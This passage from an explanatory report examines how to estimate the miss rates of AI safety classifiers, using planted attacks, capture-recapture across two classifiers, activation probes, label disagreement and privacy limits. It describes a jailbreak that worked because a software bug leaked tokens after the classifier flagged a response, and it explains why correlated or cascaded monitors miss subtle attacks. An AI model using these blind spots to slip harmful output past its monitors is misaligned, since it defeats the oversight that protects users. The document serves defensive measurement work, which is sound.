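Planted attacks also test the whole system, including the software around the classifiers. One of Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers appeared to find a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier flagged the answer. An offline test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

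Estimating a miss rate from planted attacks assumes that they resemble the ones real users send. In a simulation built from public datasets, Sandoval and Topcu added harmful material from ten categories to a stream screened by Llama Guard 3. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of the harmful items, depending on the category. A developer who planted only one category could report either figure as the miss rate, depending on which category they chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the model's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

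#### Using the overlap between two classifiers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many harmful exchanges there are from those that two classifiers catch:

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

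If A and B work independently, B catches the same share of A's cases as of all harmful cases. In the earlier example, A caught 70, B caught 60, and both caught 50 of the same cases, so the estimated total is 70 × 60/50 = 84 harmful cases. Together the classifiers caught 80, so they appear to have missed only 4, which puts their combined recall at 95%.

In fact there were 100 harmful exchanges, and the pair missed 20. The estimate is too low because the classifiers tend to catch the same cases. B caught 60% of all harmful exchanges but 71% of those that A caught. They had 50 catches in common, a correlation of 0.36, where independent classifiers would have had only 42. Because the estimate divides by this overlap, any positive correlation makes it too low. A negative correlation, as when each classifier specializes in attacks that the other misses, makes it too high.

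Differences in difficulty alone can cause a large error. In the earlier case, 80% of attacks are crude and both classifiers catch them all, while 20% are subtle and each classifier independently misses half. Out of 100 attacks, each classifier catches 90, including 85 that both catch. The estimated total is 90 × 90/85 = 95.3. Together the classifiers catch 95, so they appear to miss almost nothing, although they miss 5. If reviewers can separate the two types, they can apply the formula to the subtle attacks alone, where each classifier catches 10, including 5 that both catch. This gives the correct total of 20. But reviewers may not know which differences between attacks matter, and no grouping helps with a type of attack that neither classifier ever catches.

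The formula fails if A and B are the two stages of a cascade. The second stage receives only what the first escalates, so A has already caught everything B catches. The overlap then equals B's total, and the estimate equals the number A caught, as if the first stage had missed nothing. Both classifiers have to run on the same traffic, regardless of each other's output.

#### Estimating errors without labels

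Sandoval and Topcu propose a way to estimate what share of the exchanges that a safety classifier passed should have been flagged. They train probes on the classifier's own activations to estimate the probability that each of its decisions is wrong, then average these probabilities over all the exchanges it passed. The method needs no new labels as long as traffic stays the same.

The method assumes calibration, which means that of the decisions the probe gives a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10% are wrong. On the datasets that Sandoval and Topcu used, the average calibration error was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. That is good enough for correcting individual decisions but too coarse for measuring rare harm. If 1 in 10,000 passed exchanges is harmful, a calibration error of 0.01 percentage points, about a hundredth of that average, would be as large as the rate the developer wants to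 measure. Calibration can also fail when attackers change their methods, which is when a new estimate would be most useful.

The probes may be more useful as an alarm. When Sandoval and Topcu gradually increased the share of new harmful material in their simulated traffic, the alarm went off in all 100 runs. But half of the alarms came only after attacks had reached about 11.5% of traffic, more than a thousand times the rate of 1 in 10,000 used in these examples.

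### Disagreement about labels

All methods that rely on reviewers assume that the reviewers can recognize harm. When harmful exchanges are rare, even a very good reviewer makes more errors than there are harmful exchanges. In a million labels, a reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful would produce about 1,000 false cases alongside at most 100 real ones. A second, more careful review of everything marked harmful can remove most of the false cases, but it can't recover harmful exchanges that the first reviewer missed.

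High agreement can hide this problem, as it did with ToxicChat. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to judge whether exchanges violated a policy, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two labelers achieve. Kappa was 0.84 in the first dataset but only 0.77 in the second, where the model and the humans would have agreed on about 70% of items by chance. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, chance agreement rises to 99.98%.

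Some disagreement comes from the policy and not from careless reading. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's hate benchmark, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. *SIRF* has a separate "gray" class for cases that the system never decides automatically. At 95% precision, no model tested found more than 19.2% of the gray cases.

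Disputed labels affect capture-recapture estimates disproportionately. In the example with 100 harmful exchanges, both classifiers caught 50, A alone caught 20 and B alone caught 10, so the estimated number of shared misses is 20 × 10/50 = 4. If reviewers decide that half of the cases each classifier caught alone were harmless, the estimate falls to 10 × 5/50 = 1. Cases that only one classifier flags are likely to be borderline, so the estimate depends most on labels that reviewers are unsure of.

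### Privacy

Estimating how many harmful conversations the classifiers miss requires reading conversations that none of them flagged. If a random sample of a million exchanges contains 100 harmful ones, the other 999,900 belong to people who did nothing wrong. Reviewing only flagged cases intrudes on far fewer people and is easier to justify, which gives developers another reason to collect data that is subject to verification bias.

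Developers can remove identifying details from conversations before labeling them, but this can change the labels. OpenAI measured more fabricated facts in GPT-5.5's answers than in GPT-5.4 Thinking's, but suspects that some were false positives caused by its de-identification process, which may have affected the two models differently. Removing account information also hides patterns across conversations, such as a user asking for a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time.

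Automatic labeling reduces the number of people who read private conversations, and OpenAI uses it for its traffic estimates. But a model that labels exchanges for harm is another safety classifier, and it may miss the same attacks as the ensemble it checks. Suppose an ensemble catches 80 of 100 harmful exchanges, and the labeling model flags those 80 but only 10 of the 20 the ensemble missed. The ensemble's measured recall is then 80/90, or 89%, when its true recall is 80%. To detect this error, people would have to read a sample of the exchanges that both the ensemble and the labeling model passed.
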